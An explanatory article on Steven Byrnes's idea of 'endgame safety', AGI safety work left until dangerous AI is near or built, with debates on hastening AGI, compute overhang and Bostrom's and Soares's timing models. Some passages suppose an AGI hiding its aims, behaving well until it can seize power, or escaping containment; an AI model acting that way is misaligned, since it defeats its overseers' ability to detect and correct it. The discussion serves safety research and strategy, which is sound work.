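# Steven Byrnes's "endgame safety": AI safety work left until AGI is close or already built

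## What Byrnes means by endgame safety

Endgame safety is artificial intelligence (AI) safety work done shortly before or just after people start running AI powerful enough to escape human control permanently. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, proposed the term on 24 January 2023 in *“Endgame safety” for AGI*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss how to make advanced AI safe. He did not claim to be original, and shared the term because a couple of people had found it useful. He argues that this late work is important and unavoidable, but that this is no reason to hurry AI development or put off safety research that people can do today.

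Byrnes is a physicist by training. According to the Foresight Institute's *Steven Byrnes*, he worked in academia and industry before turning to AI safety. He now works in Boston as a research fellow at the Astera Institute, mostly on the safety of brain-like AGI, his term for a future AI that learns and plans using algorithms like the human brain's.

### AGI, alignment and capabilities research

People use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) for very different things. In *Artificial General Intelligence* (2024), a Q&A for a broad audience, Byrnes gives the example of an AI that is handed some starting money, asked to found a company, and does so as skilfully as the best human chief executive who works remotely. Millions of copies can do the same in parallel, at ten cents an hour each. He says ChatGPT is definitely not this kind of AI.

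In the endgame post, Byrnes counts an AI algorithm as AGI if it could get irreversibly out of control and cause a catastrophe, regardless of how it works. It could be a descendant of today's large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, or the brain-like kind that Byrnes expects.

Byrnes calls an AGI aligned if its motivations are the ones its designers had in mind, and safe if what it actually does leads to no catastrophic accident. An AGI can have one property without the other. If the owners of an aligned AGI ask it to design a better successor, it may try in good faith and still produce one with the wrong motivations. An AGI whose aims nobody knows might do no harm inside a sealed machine with no way out, though it would probably not do much good there either. Endgame safety covers safety work in the broad sense, including alignment research, containment, testing, and the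 planning that people in the field call strategy.

Capabilities research makes AI systems more capable, whatever its effect on safety, and safety researchers often want its results. Byrnes says a colleague will sometimes ask him how he thinks future AGI will work. He declines to answer, because if his ideas are right they might speed up AGI. The colleague protests that the answer would help with safety research. Byrnes thinks the colleague is trying to do endgame safety too early, because the project depends on a fact about capabilities that nobody has published yet.

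### The definition and its two parts

Byrnes uses “endgame safety” to mean all the AGI safety work “that we couldn't or didn't do ahead of time”. This work happens “in the very last moments before (or even after)” people start experimenting with dangerous AGI algorithms.

Endgame safety includes both work that nobody could have done earlier and work that somebody could have done but nobody did, and the two are easy to confuse. The first kind depends on an input that doesn't exist yet, such as finished code, a working system, or a fact about how AGI learns. More money and diligence in 2023 would not have supplied it. The second kind had all the inputs it needed, but was neglected because the people who might have done it were busy, had no funding, or never thought of it.

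The amount of endgame safety work therefore depends partly on how much researchers finish beforehand. Each project they postpone adds to it, because the term covers work that could have been done earlier as well as problems that exist only once AGI exists.

Byrnes says that everyone agrees endgame safety is "unavoidable", and he supports this with the example of a task that nobody could do early. The claim is close to a truism for that kind of task, but for neglected work it is more of a forecast. Some things that could have been done earlier will surely remain undone by the endgame, though people can influence how many.

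Byrnes is less precise about the timing than about the reasons. He doesn't say how long the “very last moments” last, and they could be weeks or years. The words “or even after” allow for a case in which people run a dangerous algorithm, contain it, and keep studying it. The key word is “irreversibly”, which Byrnes illustrates with an engineering comparison in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* (2026). Friends of his built a sensor for the Parker Solar Probe, a spacecraft that flies through the Sun's outer atmosphere. They could test it against heat and radiation on the ground, but it had to work the first time it flew there. Developers can likewise run some tests on an AGI safely, he argues, but there will be an unrepeatable first time that AGIs act freely in the world with a chance to entrench their own power.

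It may be hard to tell when the endgame has begun. If AI systems automate most research before AGI arrives, the start seems hard to define. One commenter on *“Endgame safety” for AGI* who considered this case tentatively suggested the point at which AIs can do half of the research work of 2022. A reader of *Artificial General Intelligence* raised a related doubt, that if AI improves by small steps, a better ChatGPT differs from a new intelligent species only in degree. Byrnes does not rely on a clear signal, and wrote in a 2025 exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum that nobody will know how far off AGI is, or how early preparation should have started, until it is too late. If so, people might recognise the endgame only when they are well into it, or afterwards.

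### The source-code example

Byrnes gives what he calls an especially straightforward example of safety work that has to wait. Once programmers have written the source code of an AGI, somebody can go through it line by line and ask what would happen if that line had a bug. They can also ask what would happen if a cosmic ray, a fast particle from space, struck a memory chip and flipped a bit, turning a stored 0 into a 1. They can also write unit tests, small programs that each check one piece of the larger program.

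Suppose one line of an AGI's code limits it to running 100 copies of itself. If a cosmic ray flips the twenty-first bit from the right in that number, it adds 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, and the limit becomes 1,048,676. Whether that is a catastrophe or a nuisance depends on the rest of the program and the hardware. Another line might compare the limit with a backup and stop everything if the two disagree, or the hardware might be unable to hold a million copies. An analyst needs the actual code to find out, and nobody will have it before the endgame.

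Byrnes's old job probably influenced the example. From 2015 to 2021 he worked at an engineering research firm, where colleagues built devices such as guidance systems for submarine-launched nuclear missiles. He writes in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* that such engineers model everything from the tolerances of single components to the performance of the whole device, including how likely each component is to fail and what happens if it does. For software, they separate verification, which checks the code against the design specification, from validation, which checks the specification against what the software will have to do in the real world.

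Even in Byrnes's clearest example of endgame work, only verification has to wait for the code. Validation needs a specification of what the AGI should be like, which people could in principle work on now if they knew how. Byrnes says he doesn't. He guesses that the specification would have to describe the AGI's motivation or disposition, because the value of an AGI that runs companies is that it does things nobody could have listed beforehand.

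A line-by-line check of the source code would also cover a brain-like AGI's learning procedure but nothing the AGI had learned. Byrnes expects such an AGI to learn its picture of the world from scratch, until that picture runs to terabytes and contains concepts that no human has had.

The other, vaguer class of endgame work that Byrnes has in mind concerns “bigger-picture important things to know about AGI” that people notice only while building it. He gives no examples, which is to be expected, since anything he could name in 2023 would already have been noticed. He says only that he imagines there will be many. The evidence for this class is therefore weaker than for the code example, though engineering experience gives it some support. On the projects Byrnes saw, teams assumed that their models left something out, so they designed tests to produce large amounts of data to compare with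 the models, rather than just a pass or a fail.

The two classes call for different preparation. A laboratory can schedule a code review, and train people for it, years before any of the code is written. It can do little to prepare for discoveries that nobody can list in advance, beyond keeping some time and able people free.

### Four tasks and a blurred line

Checking whether a particular newly trained AGI is hiding its aims from its developers is endgame safety of the “couldn't” kind. Good methods may exist beforehand, but someone still has to apply them to that system, which they can't do until it exists.

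Endgame safety can include work that people could have done earlier. For example, engineers can already build a secure sandbox, a sealed computing environment in which developers can train and test an AGI without its reaching the internet, and Byrnes would like them to. Building it before developers need it is advance work, meaning safety work done before the endgame. If no usable sandbox exists when developers first need one, the same job becomes endgame safety.

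Byrnes's own research is mostly work done before the endgame. He tries to work out how innate drives in the human brain lead people to care about one another, hoping that designers can give an AGI something similar. He can do this now because it draws on existing neuroscience. Whatever he and others don't finish will be left for the endgame, so a single research programme can include both early and endgame work.

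The borderline case is a lie detector for AI, a tool that reads a system's internal activity and flags deception. Researchers can build one now and try it on LLMs. If AGI turns out to resemble LLMs, most of that work will carry over and they will only have to recheck it during the endgame. If AGI runs on quite different algorithms, they may have to redo much of it. Without knowing what AGI will look like, nobody can say how much of the work people can do in advance, and it could be anywhere from a little to nearly all.

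Byrnes addresses such cases in a footnote. He admits that he writes as though there were a sharp line between endgame safety and everything else, when the reality is surely a continuum, but he does not think this matters for anything in the post. A task's place on the continuum depends on how much of its value people can get early, and it can shift as AI improves. One commenter who agreed with Byrnes pointed out that if machine learning had stayed at its 2007 level for fifty years, alignment research would at some point have stalled for lack of anything to test ideas on. The same commenter thought the field was very far from any such limit in 2023.

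Byrnes seems right that his argument doesn't depend on a sharp line between work that has to wait for the endgame and work that can be done now. It requires that a good deal of useful work can be done now, which can be true even if the two kinds lie on a continuum. The lack of a sharp line matters more to someone choosing between projects, who has to guess how much of today's results will still apply to a real AGI.

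### Two bad arguments and their more sensible cousins

The rest of *“Endgame safety” for AGI* discusses two ways Byrnes thinks the idea misleads people. He pairs each argument he calls bad with a “more sensible cousin”, a version that a careful person might hold.

| | The argument he calls bad | The more sensible cousin | His verdict on the cousin |
|---|---|---|---|
| **When AGI arrives** | Endgame safety is very important, so people should bring the endgame about as soon as possible and get to work on it. | Endgame safety is the main thing to think about; it is likelier to succeed if it happens sooner; therefore people should make it happen sooner. | Strong disagreement |
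| **Where the effort goes** | Researchers in the endgame will know more about AGI, so resources should move from present safety research to theirs. | Some safety work belongs to the present and some to the endgame, and people should plan for both. | Obviously true |

Both bad arguments start from the idea that late safety work is especially valuable. One is for hastening AGI, and the other is for moving money and researchers to endgame work, which wouldn't change when the endgame comes. A person could consistently want either one without the other. For example, a funder might save up for the endgame while hoping that it is decades away.

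Byrnes's two replies are more closely connected than the layout suggests. The argument for hastening AGI starts from the premise that endgame safety is the main thing. Byrnes objects mainly to that premise, and he gives his reasons later, when he discusses moving resources. If late research were so much better than early research that little else counted, both of his conclusions would be in doubt. He accepts that people should plan for both kinds of work, so his disagreement with those who would wait is about how much of each to do.

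Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher whom Byrnes had linked as an example of the cousin in favour of hastening, doubted that anyone holds the bad arguments. He complained in the comments that Byrnes had mischaracterised his opponents. Shah knew of nobody who seriously believed the plain argument for hastening, and feared that the post would mainly make readers who already agreed with Byrnes more confident, by making the other side look stupid. Byrnes replied that he had seen the argument many times, but he had trouble finding examples apart from one commenter on the same page. He then moved the cousin from a footnote into the main text and expanded it, added a note that bad arguments for a conclusion do not rule out good ones, and said that he regretted the snarky tone. Shah withdrew his downvote. Shah had the stronger case here, because the cousin is the version of the argument for hastening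 that needs an answer, and Byrnes could attribute it by name to Shah and, more loosely, to Kaj Sotala, another writer on AI risk.

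## Whether AGI should come sooner so that the work can start

In *“Endgame safety” for AGI*, Byrnes argues against hurrying AGI along. He writes that bringing the endgame forward by N years is basically the same as having every alignment and strategy researcher hibernate for N years and then go back to work. He says it would clearly be better to let them do what they can during those years and carry on afterwards.

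Suppose AGI is due in twenty years and the endgame will last two. Researchers then get twenty years of advance work and two of endgame work. If somebody hastens AGI by five years, researchers start the endgame work sooner but still get only two years of it, and they lose five years of advance work. That loss matters if there is useful work to do before the endgame, and Byrnes thinks there is plenty. His examples include a list of 200 projects in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models.

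The comparison depends on the example's assumption that the endgame lasts two years either way. Suppose instead that hastening AGI removes N years of advance work but adds D years to the endgame, and that one year of advance work is worth p years of endgame work. Then hastening helps safety when D > pN. Byrnes's comparison covers the case where D is zero.

Byrnes seems to have been aware of this. A comment that is almost certainly his, under Kaj Sotala's *Confused why a “capabilities research is good for alignment progress” position isn't discussed more* (2022), makes the hibernation comparison in almost the same words. The commenter says the real crux is whether more capabilities research now would make AGI development more gradual. He grants that if it would, there is at least a chance that the research is good on balance.

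### Compute overhang and the length of the endgame

Takeoff is the transition from the first AGI to AI far beyond human ability, and its speed depends partly on computing power. If the first AGI needs all of the largest supercomputer, its owners can't run ten copies until somebody builds nine more supercomputers like it. Building them would give people time to study the first copy. If the AGI needs only a thousandth of the chips that already exist, a thousand copies could soon be running. The spare chips are called a compute overhang. The world's stock of chips keeps growing, so the later someone finds the right algorithms, the larger the overhang is likely to be. This is the main reason to think that delay would shorten the endgame.

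One commenter under Sotala's essay imagined an AGI built in 1999 or 2009 that needed a specialised supercomputer, when the world had only one or two of them. The commenter asked whether this would be better than an AGI that arrives in 2029 and can run on dozens or billions of machines. Another commenter thought it might be, but only if it then took years to build more supercomputers or adapt the code to ordinary ones. If that took only months, the catastrophe would just happen earlier.

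Sotala expected capabilities research to go more slowly in 2022 than it would later, when researchers would have more computing power and understand the brain better. Doing it early would therefore spread it over more years and give safety researchers longer to use what they learned from it. He had once worked on AI strategy, including how quickly an AI could become superintelligent, but he gave it up because he knew so little about what AGI would look like that one wrong assumption could make a whole paper meaningless.

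He also pointed to the rise of deep learning, the method behind LLMs. Redwood Research, a safety organisation, was studying language models because it believed they posed problems similar to some long-term ones. This research wasn't possible before such models existed. If deep learning had arrived later and closer to AGI, groups like Redwood would have had less time for it.

A commenter, apparently the alignment researcher John Wentworth, agreed that people need to understand how AGI works, but said that most capabilities research doesn't try to find out. An engineer who tests a new engine and sees it run better than expected gets only a few bits of information, and has to put thermometers and pressure sensors inside to learn why. Sotala replied that nobody can put sensors in an engine that doesn't exist yet. Both points seem partly right. Capabilities research produces the systems to study,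 but by 2022 it had already produced several that nobody understood, so it isn't obvious that safety researchers were short of them. Another commenter suspected that Sotala's argument had been stronger before powerful language models arrived.

One of Byrnes's two answers to the argument from overhang is that it relies on guessing which bottlenecks will come and in what order, which he thinks is very hard. In Sotala's argument, a better understanding of the brain would make later capabilities research dangerously fast. But if AGI can't be built without that understanding, somebody who wants the endgame to start early should fund neuroscience. The same research could shorten the endgame or make it start sooner, depending on what else is still missing.

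His other answer is that the overhang already exists. He expects that once people know how to make AGI, today's chips will be more than enough for a fast takeoff. If so, the extra chips built during a delay would make little difference. Byrnes admits that this is controversial. The argument fits the brain-like AGI he expects better than it fits LLMs, whose developers already use about as many chips as they can get. If AGI grows out of LLMs, the overhang may be fairly small today, and halting AI research while chip factories kept running would be a likely way to create a large one. That would be a reason to design a pause carefully, but only a weak reason to build AGI sooner.

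### Ten years or six

Another commenter under Sotala's essay asked whether safety researchers would rather have ten years, with only the last two spent on the kind of AI that will become AGI, or six years, all spent on that kind.

If an early year is worth a fraction p of a late one, the longer wait is worth 8p + 2 late years and the shorter one is worth 6. The longer wait is better when 8p + 2 > 6, which means p > 0.5. Someone who thinks advance work is 80% as useful as work on the real thing should therefore prefer the longer wait, which is worth 8.4 late years on that estimate, but at 30% it is worth only 4.4 and the shorter wait is better.

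These numbers favor hastening AGI because they assume it would increase the time spent on the right kind of AI from two years to six. If that time rose only to three years, with three early years before it, the shorter wait would be worth 3p + 3, and the longer wait would be better whenever p was above 0.2. If it stayed at two years, the longer wait would be better at any positive p, as in the hibernation comparison. The calculation also treats years as interchangeable. That is wrong if, as the safety researcher Nate Soares has argued, some research takes many years no matter how many people work on it.

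### Secrets and rival developers

Rohin Shah and Byrnes disagreed about whether anybody holds the plain argument for hastening AGI. Shah noted that Sotala wanted to lengthen the useful period, which is different from hibernating through part of it. Byrnes changed his link to call Sotala's essay "something close to" the argument, but still thought Sotala had slipped into the plain version in places. Byrnes's post addresses only one of Sotala's specific claims, the remark about neuroscience, and none of Shah's.

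Lone Pine, the one commenter Byrnes could name as probably holding the plain version, saw an unstated disagreement about infohazards (information that does harm when it spreads). Lone Pine argued that engineers can't solve a problem they aren't allowed to discuss freely. The dangerous secrets will be out in the endgame anyway, so researchers might make more progress if they could work as though it had already begun.

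Byrnes used a hypothetical to defend his own silence. Suppose he knows a secret, X, that would let Lone Pine work out an alignment idea, Y, but X is also a key ingredient for building AGI. If he keeps quiet, somebody else will publish X sooner or later, and Lone Pine can do other useful things until then and work on Y afterwards. If instead a company such as DeepMind discovers X and keeps it secret, its safety team can work out Y, with more time to do so because competitors don't have X.

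This is the hibernation argument on a smaller scale. If AGI follows five years after X becomes public, Lone Pine gets five years to work on Y whether X is published now or in 2035. Publishing now only removes the years before those five. The reply is weaker against telling a few trusted people in private, which could let them start on Y early without making X public. Byrnes responds in a footnote that he might not know the person well, that the person might reasonably want to publish, and that secrets can be “a giant awful mess”. These are practical objections, and their strength will vary from case to case.

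Another commenter gave a reason for speed that doesn't require a longer endgame, which is that safety's share of automated research could shrink as more developers catch up. In the commenter's example, AI systems do most research before AGI arrives, and OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic have the best systems. If Anthropic puts all its automated research into safety and the other two put in none, safety gets about 1/3 of the total. Two years later, two more large companies and three start-ups have caught up and care little about safety, so its share falls to about 1/8.

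In this example, the amount of safety research needn't fall. If every developer does the same amount, Anthropic does as much in one case as in the other. But it faces seven units of other research rather than two, which would probably bring dangerous systems sooner and leave less time to use the safety results. The commenter acknowledged that the example assumes early AI systems are useful for alignment research, safe enough to trust with it, and responsible for a large share of all the work done. It also assumes that people can start the endgame early without attracting the extra competitors early, which seems doubtful if they do it by building more impressive systems.

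### Bostrom's model

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the fullest later case for speed in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die, and asks what launch date would be best for people alive today.

In Bostrom's simplest model, people have forty years left on average. A successful launch would raise this to about 1,400 years, the life expectancy of someone who always had the death rate of a healthy twenty-year-old. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching now raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or when x is below about 97%. Bostrom told a critic that this doesn't show such a risk is acceptable. His later models count distant years for less, give less weight to extra years in an already long life, and include safety research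 that reduces the risk over time.

Bostrom's model most relevant to endgame safety has two phases. Phase 1 lasts until AGI is ready to deploy, and Phase 2 is a deliberate pause before launch. Phase 2 is roughly Byrnes's endgame, except that people choose how long it lasts. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" at the start of Phase 2, because researchers can finally study the real system, run it under controlled conditions and use its abilities in their work. He divides the pause into four subphases.

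| Stage | Length | Cut in the remaining risk, per year |
|---|---|---|
| **Phase 1:** theory and work on earlier systems | 0, 5, 10 or 20 years | 5% or 10% |
| **Phase 2a:** first work on the real system | 0.3 years | 70% |
| **Phase 2b:** fast progress after the easiest gains | 1 year | 25% |
| **Phase 2c:** progress at about the Phase 1 rate | 5 years | 5% or 10% |
| **Phase 2d:** slow fundamental research | no end | 2% |

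At these rates, the first 1.3 years of Phase 2 cut the risk by about 48%. Phase 1 research at 5% a year would take more than twelve years to do the same. In terms of the ten-or-six example, p is only about 0.1, or about 0.2 if Phase 1 research progresses at 10% a year. But in Phase 2c a late year is worth only about the same as an early one, and in Phase 2d it is worth less.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* includes a case where AGI is five years away, safety progress before it arrives (Phase 1) is 5% a year, and a launch today would carry a 50% risk of catastrophe. If nobody can change when AGI arrives, the best pause between its arrival and launch is 1.3 years. The risk falls to about 39% when AGI arrives and to about 20% by launch.

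Bostrom then lets the decision-maker shorten Phase 1 as well, and the best answer for the same case becomes "Wait −3.7y". He counts from the date when AGI would have arrived by default, five years from now, so this means launching 1.3 years from now. The decision-maker skips Phase 1 and takes the same pause, and the risk at launch is then about 26%.

Hastening makes the launch more dangerous in this case, even though the model assumes a large windfall. The effect is bigger when AGI is twenty years away and Phase 1 progress runs at 10% a year. With the same starting risk, the best time to launch is after 20.3 years without hastening, at a risk of about 4%, and after 4.1 years with it, at a risk of about 19%. Byrnes's comparison holds up quite well in these cases, because researchers lose years of Phase 1 work and the extra time in Phase 2, if any, doesn't make up for the loss.

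In the model, the extra risk is justified because people alive now would die during the wait. They are assumed to die at a constant rate of about 2.5% a year, so about a third of them would die in sixteen more years of waiting. This rate is too high for the near future. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, which is less than 1% of the world's population. A constant rate that gives the right average lifespan overstates deaths in the first years and understates them later, and the first years matter most when choosing between launching soon and waiting a little.

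Bostrom also assumes the windfall. He gives sensible reasons to expect one, but he chose the rates of 70% and 25% without deriving them from anything. Evidence about what researchers learn from real systems could support or undermine those rates.

The model also includes only the interests of existing people, so it leaves out the future generations that a catastrophe would prevent. One reader of the forum copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* tested how much this matters, using an earlier, simpler model from the paper. With a 20% starting risk and safety progress of 10% a year, the best wait for existing people is about 8 months, and they can expect to live another 1,120 years. If they would give up a tenth of that for the sake of future people, they should wait 11 years, which would lower the risk at launch from about 19% to about 6%.

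The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects to this restriction in *Full speed ahead!*, along with much else in the paper. It shocked him coming from Bostrom, whose earlier work on the far future gave great weight to people not yet born. He suspects it lets Bostrom argue for speed and then, if anyone complains, say he was only working out one perspective. Häggström adds that the model mostly measures wellbeing and leaves out what people want. He doubts an ordinary person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for a chance to live to 1,000. He thinks nobody should launch superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent.

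Bostrom states the restriction openly in his subtitle and text. He told critics on the forum that he wouldn't defend the restricted view as the correct one, only as one part of a more plausible view. He also says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. That answers some of the complaint about candour. The objection about consent is harder to answer, because a heart patient who chooses surgery risks only their own life. Bostrom responded to a similar criticism by saying that an analysis can inform a choice regardless of who ought to make it. This is true, but it doesn't settle whether the people now deciding how fast to develop AGI have any right to do so.

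Bostrom's case for speed also depends on developers being able to keep to a pause. He thinks the most attractive pause is one in which the leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions, but he says it is unclear who is ahead and that any lead is only a few months. That might cover Phase 2a, which lasts less than four months, but probably not the year after it. If the pause fails completely in the five-year case, skipping Phase 1 means launching at a risk of 50% instead of 39%, and nobody gets the windfall. A government or an international agreement could sustain a longer pause, though Bostrom lists many ways that could go wrong, including a compute overhang that builds up while research is on hold. He thinks the date of AGI may be harder to change than the length of the pause, and that small changes to the pause plausibly matter more. Someone who accepts his model therefore has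 more reason to work on making a pause possible than on bringing AGI sooner.

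## Why people and money cannot make up for lost time

Even a funder who can't influence when AGI arrives must decide when to spend. The case for waiting is that endgame researchers will know how AGI works and will probably have test results from early versions, so a dollar should buy more safety then than now. Byrnes accepts in *"Endgame safety" for AGI* that they will be better positioned to do safety work in some ways. Bostrom's safety windfall expresses the same advantage in numbers.

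Byrnes argues that endgame researchers will be much worse off in some ways, mostly because they will be short of time. A funder who saves money for a later decade still loses the years in between. Suppose a foundation can afford 100 years of researchers' salaries. It can pay ten people for ten years, or wait and pay a hundred people during a one-year endgame. If the job is to test a hundred separate parts of a system, the hundred people will probably do it better, because they have the real system in front of them. But if the job has ten year-long steps that each depend on the result of the one before, the hundred people will finish only the first step.

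### What late researchers will lack

Byrnes expects that a careful developer with AGI nearly ready will have to deploy it soon, because otherwise a less careful rival probably will. The developer's safety team therefore has to finish its work before the rival is ready to deploy.

Hiring more people helps less than one might hope, because most work doesn't go ten times faster with ten times the staff. An employer who suddenly wants a thousand safety researchers will also have to take people who know less or need training. Byrnes therefore counts teaching now as a way to help with the endgame. Universities have started to do some of this. Boaz Barak teaches Harvard's *CS 2881 AI Safety* (2026), which requires applicants to complete an assignment before the course begins, without guaranteeing them a place. Roth's *Mathematical Foundations of AI Alignment* teaches graduate students the theory,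 including when a machine should let a person switch it off. Students from either course could have years of experience by the endgame, which new recruits could not gain quickly.

Conceptual research may need years even with good researchers. Some of it is what researchers call deconfusion, which means finding the right way to think about a problem that nobody can yet state properly. Other people then have to accept the new ideas. That takes better arguments, more evidence and teaching materials, and Byrnes thinks it sometimes also takes waiting for stubborn opponents to die, as with evolution and plate tectonics. His current example is Jeff Hawkins, a co-founder of the neuroscience company Numenta, who read a book about AI risk and thought all its arguments were stupid. One commenter objected that Hawkins has reasons and that Byrnes was the one being dismissive. Byrnes has answered Hawkins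 at length, but the example is good evidence of slow progress only to someone who already thinks Byrnes is right. Broad agreement may also matter less if only a few people at a few companies make the important decisions.

Tools such as secure sandboxes also take time. Engineers have to design, build and test them, then fix what breaks, and they often can't find one fault until they have repaired another.

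Researchers who start late will also have little influence over which kind of AGI people build. *Differential technological development* quotes Bostrom's definition of the strategy in its title, which is to slow dangerous technologies and speed up those that reduce risk. If early safety work suggests that one design is easier to control than another, developers can favour it while both are far from finished. Once everybody knows a path to AGI and has nearly completed it, a safer design that is five years behind has little chance of catching up. Researchers might even discover during the endgame that the whole approach is wrong, and have no time to start again.

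Byrnes thinks that delaying AGI is already hard and will get harder as a growing number of powerful groups see it as within reach. Each additional group could break an agreement to wait. If each group independently has a 90% chance of keeping its word, an agreement among three groups has a 73% chance of holding, and an agreement among ten has a 35% chance.

Byrnes adds that the endgame may already have begun. In 2023 he didn't think it had, but he couldn't rule out that AGI needed no important new insights, and he wanted some people to plan for that possibility. A funder who is still saving money when the endgame begins will have waited too long.

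### Soares's model of serial time

In 2022, Nate Soares, whom Byrnes cites on conceptual research, gave a hypothetical example in which aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of work. People can do 900 of these in parallel, in pieces of five years, so 180 people could finish them in five years. Soares finds it more realistic to imagine 1,800 people working for ten years, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half of the time. The other 100 person-years consist of four pieces that each need at least 25 years of calendar time, called serial time, however many people help.

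If AGI is 26 years off, researchers who start on the four long pieces today finish with a year to spare. If some capabilities research lets people complete all 900 person-years of parallel work but brings AGI two years closer, each long piece is a year short when AGI arrives. Researchers have then done 996 of the 1,000 person-years, but the AGI is still not aligned.

Soares chose numbers close to the point where hastening AGI starts to do harm. In this model, hastening AGI by one year would do no harm, and neither would hastening it by two if it were 40 years off. Soares says his real picture is more complicated, though he also thinks 25 years is optimistic for the kind of work he has in mind. The model shows how serial time could be the limit, but anyone who uses it still has to show that alignment work includes long stretches that must be done in sequence.

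One reader asked whether building AGI also divides into serial and parallel work. If it does, only the serial work brings AGI closer, and a researcher who does some parallel capabilities work for the sake of safety may not shorten the time left at all. The reader guessed that Soares would see little serial work left in capabilities. That seems to be an important part of their disagreement, because the exchange of 900 years for two looks much less alarming if the two years would not actually be lost.

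Soares's rule of thumb is that research is easier to split among many people when it is close to observing today's systems than when it needs a good theory. Many researchers could study the first artificial mind in parallel, but he doubts that a large group could have produced general relativity much faster than Einstein did. He also thinks fields often grow up around slightly wrong concepts, until a new generation knows enough to see the problem and is young enough to try something else. If alignment needs three rounds of this, five years of intense work won't be enough.

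Soares had also noticed that talented newcomers to alignment tend to start their own research programmes and do little to speed up existing ones. If every programme takes 30 years to succeed, adding more of them saves no time. He grants that their lengths differ, so more programmes should help a little. For example, if the lengths are spread evenly between 20 and 40 years, the average time until the first success is 30 years with one programme, 24 with four and 22 with nine, and it never falls below 20 however many are added.

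Several people doubted the premise. One commenter pointed out that all of Soares's examples come from mathematics and theory, where work is unusually serial. Engineering work is much easier to divide among people, as rapid technological progress in wartime shows. Soares's side replied that the examples are theoretical because alignment is still at that stage: nobody knows what a solution would involve even in principle, and once somebody does, many engineers can work on it at once.

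That reply is reasonable if alignment needs a theory first. Another commenter thought rougher, practical methods might be enough to align AI of about human ability, which could then help people align the next, slightly stronger AI. This would work only if takeoff is slow and developers don't build anything stronger than they know how to align. The disagreement is old. A short discussion thread, *Is AI safety research less parallelizable than AI research*, traces Soares's side of it to Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI risk, and points to an interview in which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano seems to reject it.

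### Dileep George and the hope of adapting in time

Planning ahead matters less if people can deal with problems as they come up. Dileep George, a DeepMind researcher whose work spans AI and neuroscience, takes roughly this view. He said in a podcast interview that AI will develop gradually, and that people will notice the problems and risks it causes and adapt. People have made many technologies safer in this way, so Byrnes has to explain why AGI would be different.

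In an open reply in July 2024, Byrnes tried to persuade Dileep George to work first on how to give brain-like AGI good motivations. Both men expect such an AGI to use the learning algorithm of the human cortex, which George is trying to work out. Byrnes doubts that more detail about the cortex will help with motivations, since the brain's innate drives come mainly from other parts.

Byrnes accepts that development will be gradual, but thinks people will ignore most of it. A new algorithm attracts little attention while it does worse than LLMs, and George's papers have few readers even among AI researchers. The period for adapting starts when the algorithm causes problems that everyone can see, and ends when it can escape human control for good. Byrnes guesses this period could last a couple of years, or no time at all, because the world already has the chips, software and engineers to scale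 up a new algorithm quickly.

AGI could also become more dangerous without causing a series of worsening accidents. People planning a coup don't usually stage several feeble ones first, and a capable AGI with bad aims would have the same reason to behave well until it could win. Even obvious problems can last. The Soviet Union signed a treaty against biological weapons and secretly kept making them. Doctors have had plenty of cancer patients to study and still can't cure most cancers reliably. Byrnes admits he picked such examples to suit his case, and they show only that noticing a problem doesn't guarantee a solution.

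Events in 2026 give each of them some support. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed that the time to panic was when AI agents broke out of containment and AI solved the most famous problems in mathematics. Both have now happened. These warning signs came before any catastrophe, as George would expect, but Aaronson complains that many people responded by choosing a later sign to wait for.

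Byrnes's reply is also about only one kind of AGI. If AGI grows out of LLMs instead, which Byrnes doesn't expect, people will have had years to adapt, because LLMs have had the whole world's attention for several years already. George's hope is more plausible in that case.

### Problems that had waited for decades

Soares wrote before AI could do much original research, so a serial year in his model is a year of human thought. AI has since produced the main ideas for results that people had failed to get for decades.

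One of them concerns minimum spanning trees. Given a network in which every link has a numerical weight, the task is to connect everything using the set of links with the lowest total weight. Computer scientists wanted a method whose running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network. They had one that relied on random choices, and one without random choices that came extremely close. In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song presented a method that reaches this goal without random choices, in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026). They wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", and that they had checked, simplified and clarified the work. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, adds that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had spent about two years on the problem.

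On the same day Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about which formulas a computer can evaluate efficiently. This case is perhaps more telling, because mathematicians had developed a research programme, geometric complexity theory, to answer a closely related question, and Aaronson notes that neither proof uses it. A more direct route existed, though an observer in 2020 might well have said that mathematicians would need another generation to develop the right concepts.

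A problem that has been open for forty years doesn't necessarily need forty years of serial thought. People may have missed an idea that was within reach, and AI can try a great many ideas. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a problem needs long serial thought or people have just missed an idea, so estimates of serial time based on how long a problem has been open are less reliable.

Soares's model can be extended to include AI that speeds up the research. Suppose the long pieces need 25 years and AGI is 24 years off, which leaves them a year short. If AI does the thinking on them twice as fast as people can in the final year, researchers get 23 ordinary years plus two years' worth of thought in the last one, for a total of 25. In general, thinking k times as fast for the last t years adds (k − 1)t serial years, so at ten times human speed the last six weeks would add the missing year.

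This works only if the AI gets through the steps faster. A thousand AIs that think at human speed are equivalent to a thousand more researchers. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, an essay for the research institute Epoch AI, the economist Trammell (2026) explains why adding researchers speeds up work only to a point. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. Within an AI experiment, later computations have to wait for earlier ones. More chips let researchers run more experiments at the same time, but only faster chips or other technical advances shorten each one.

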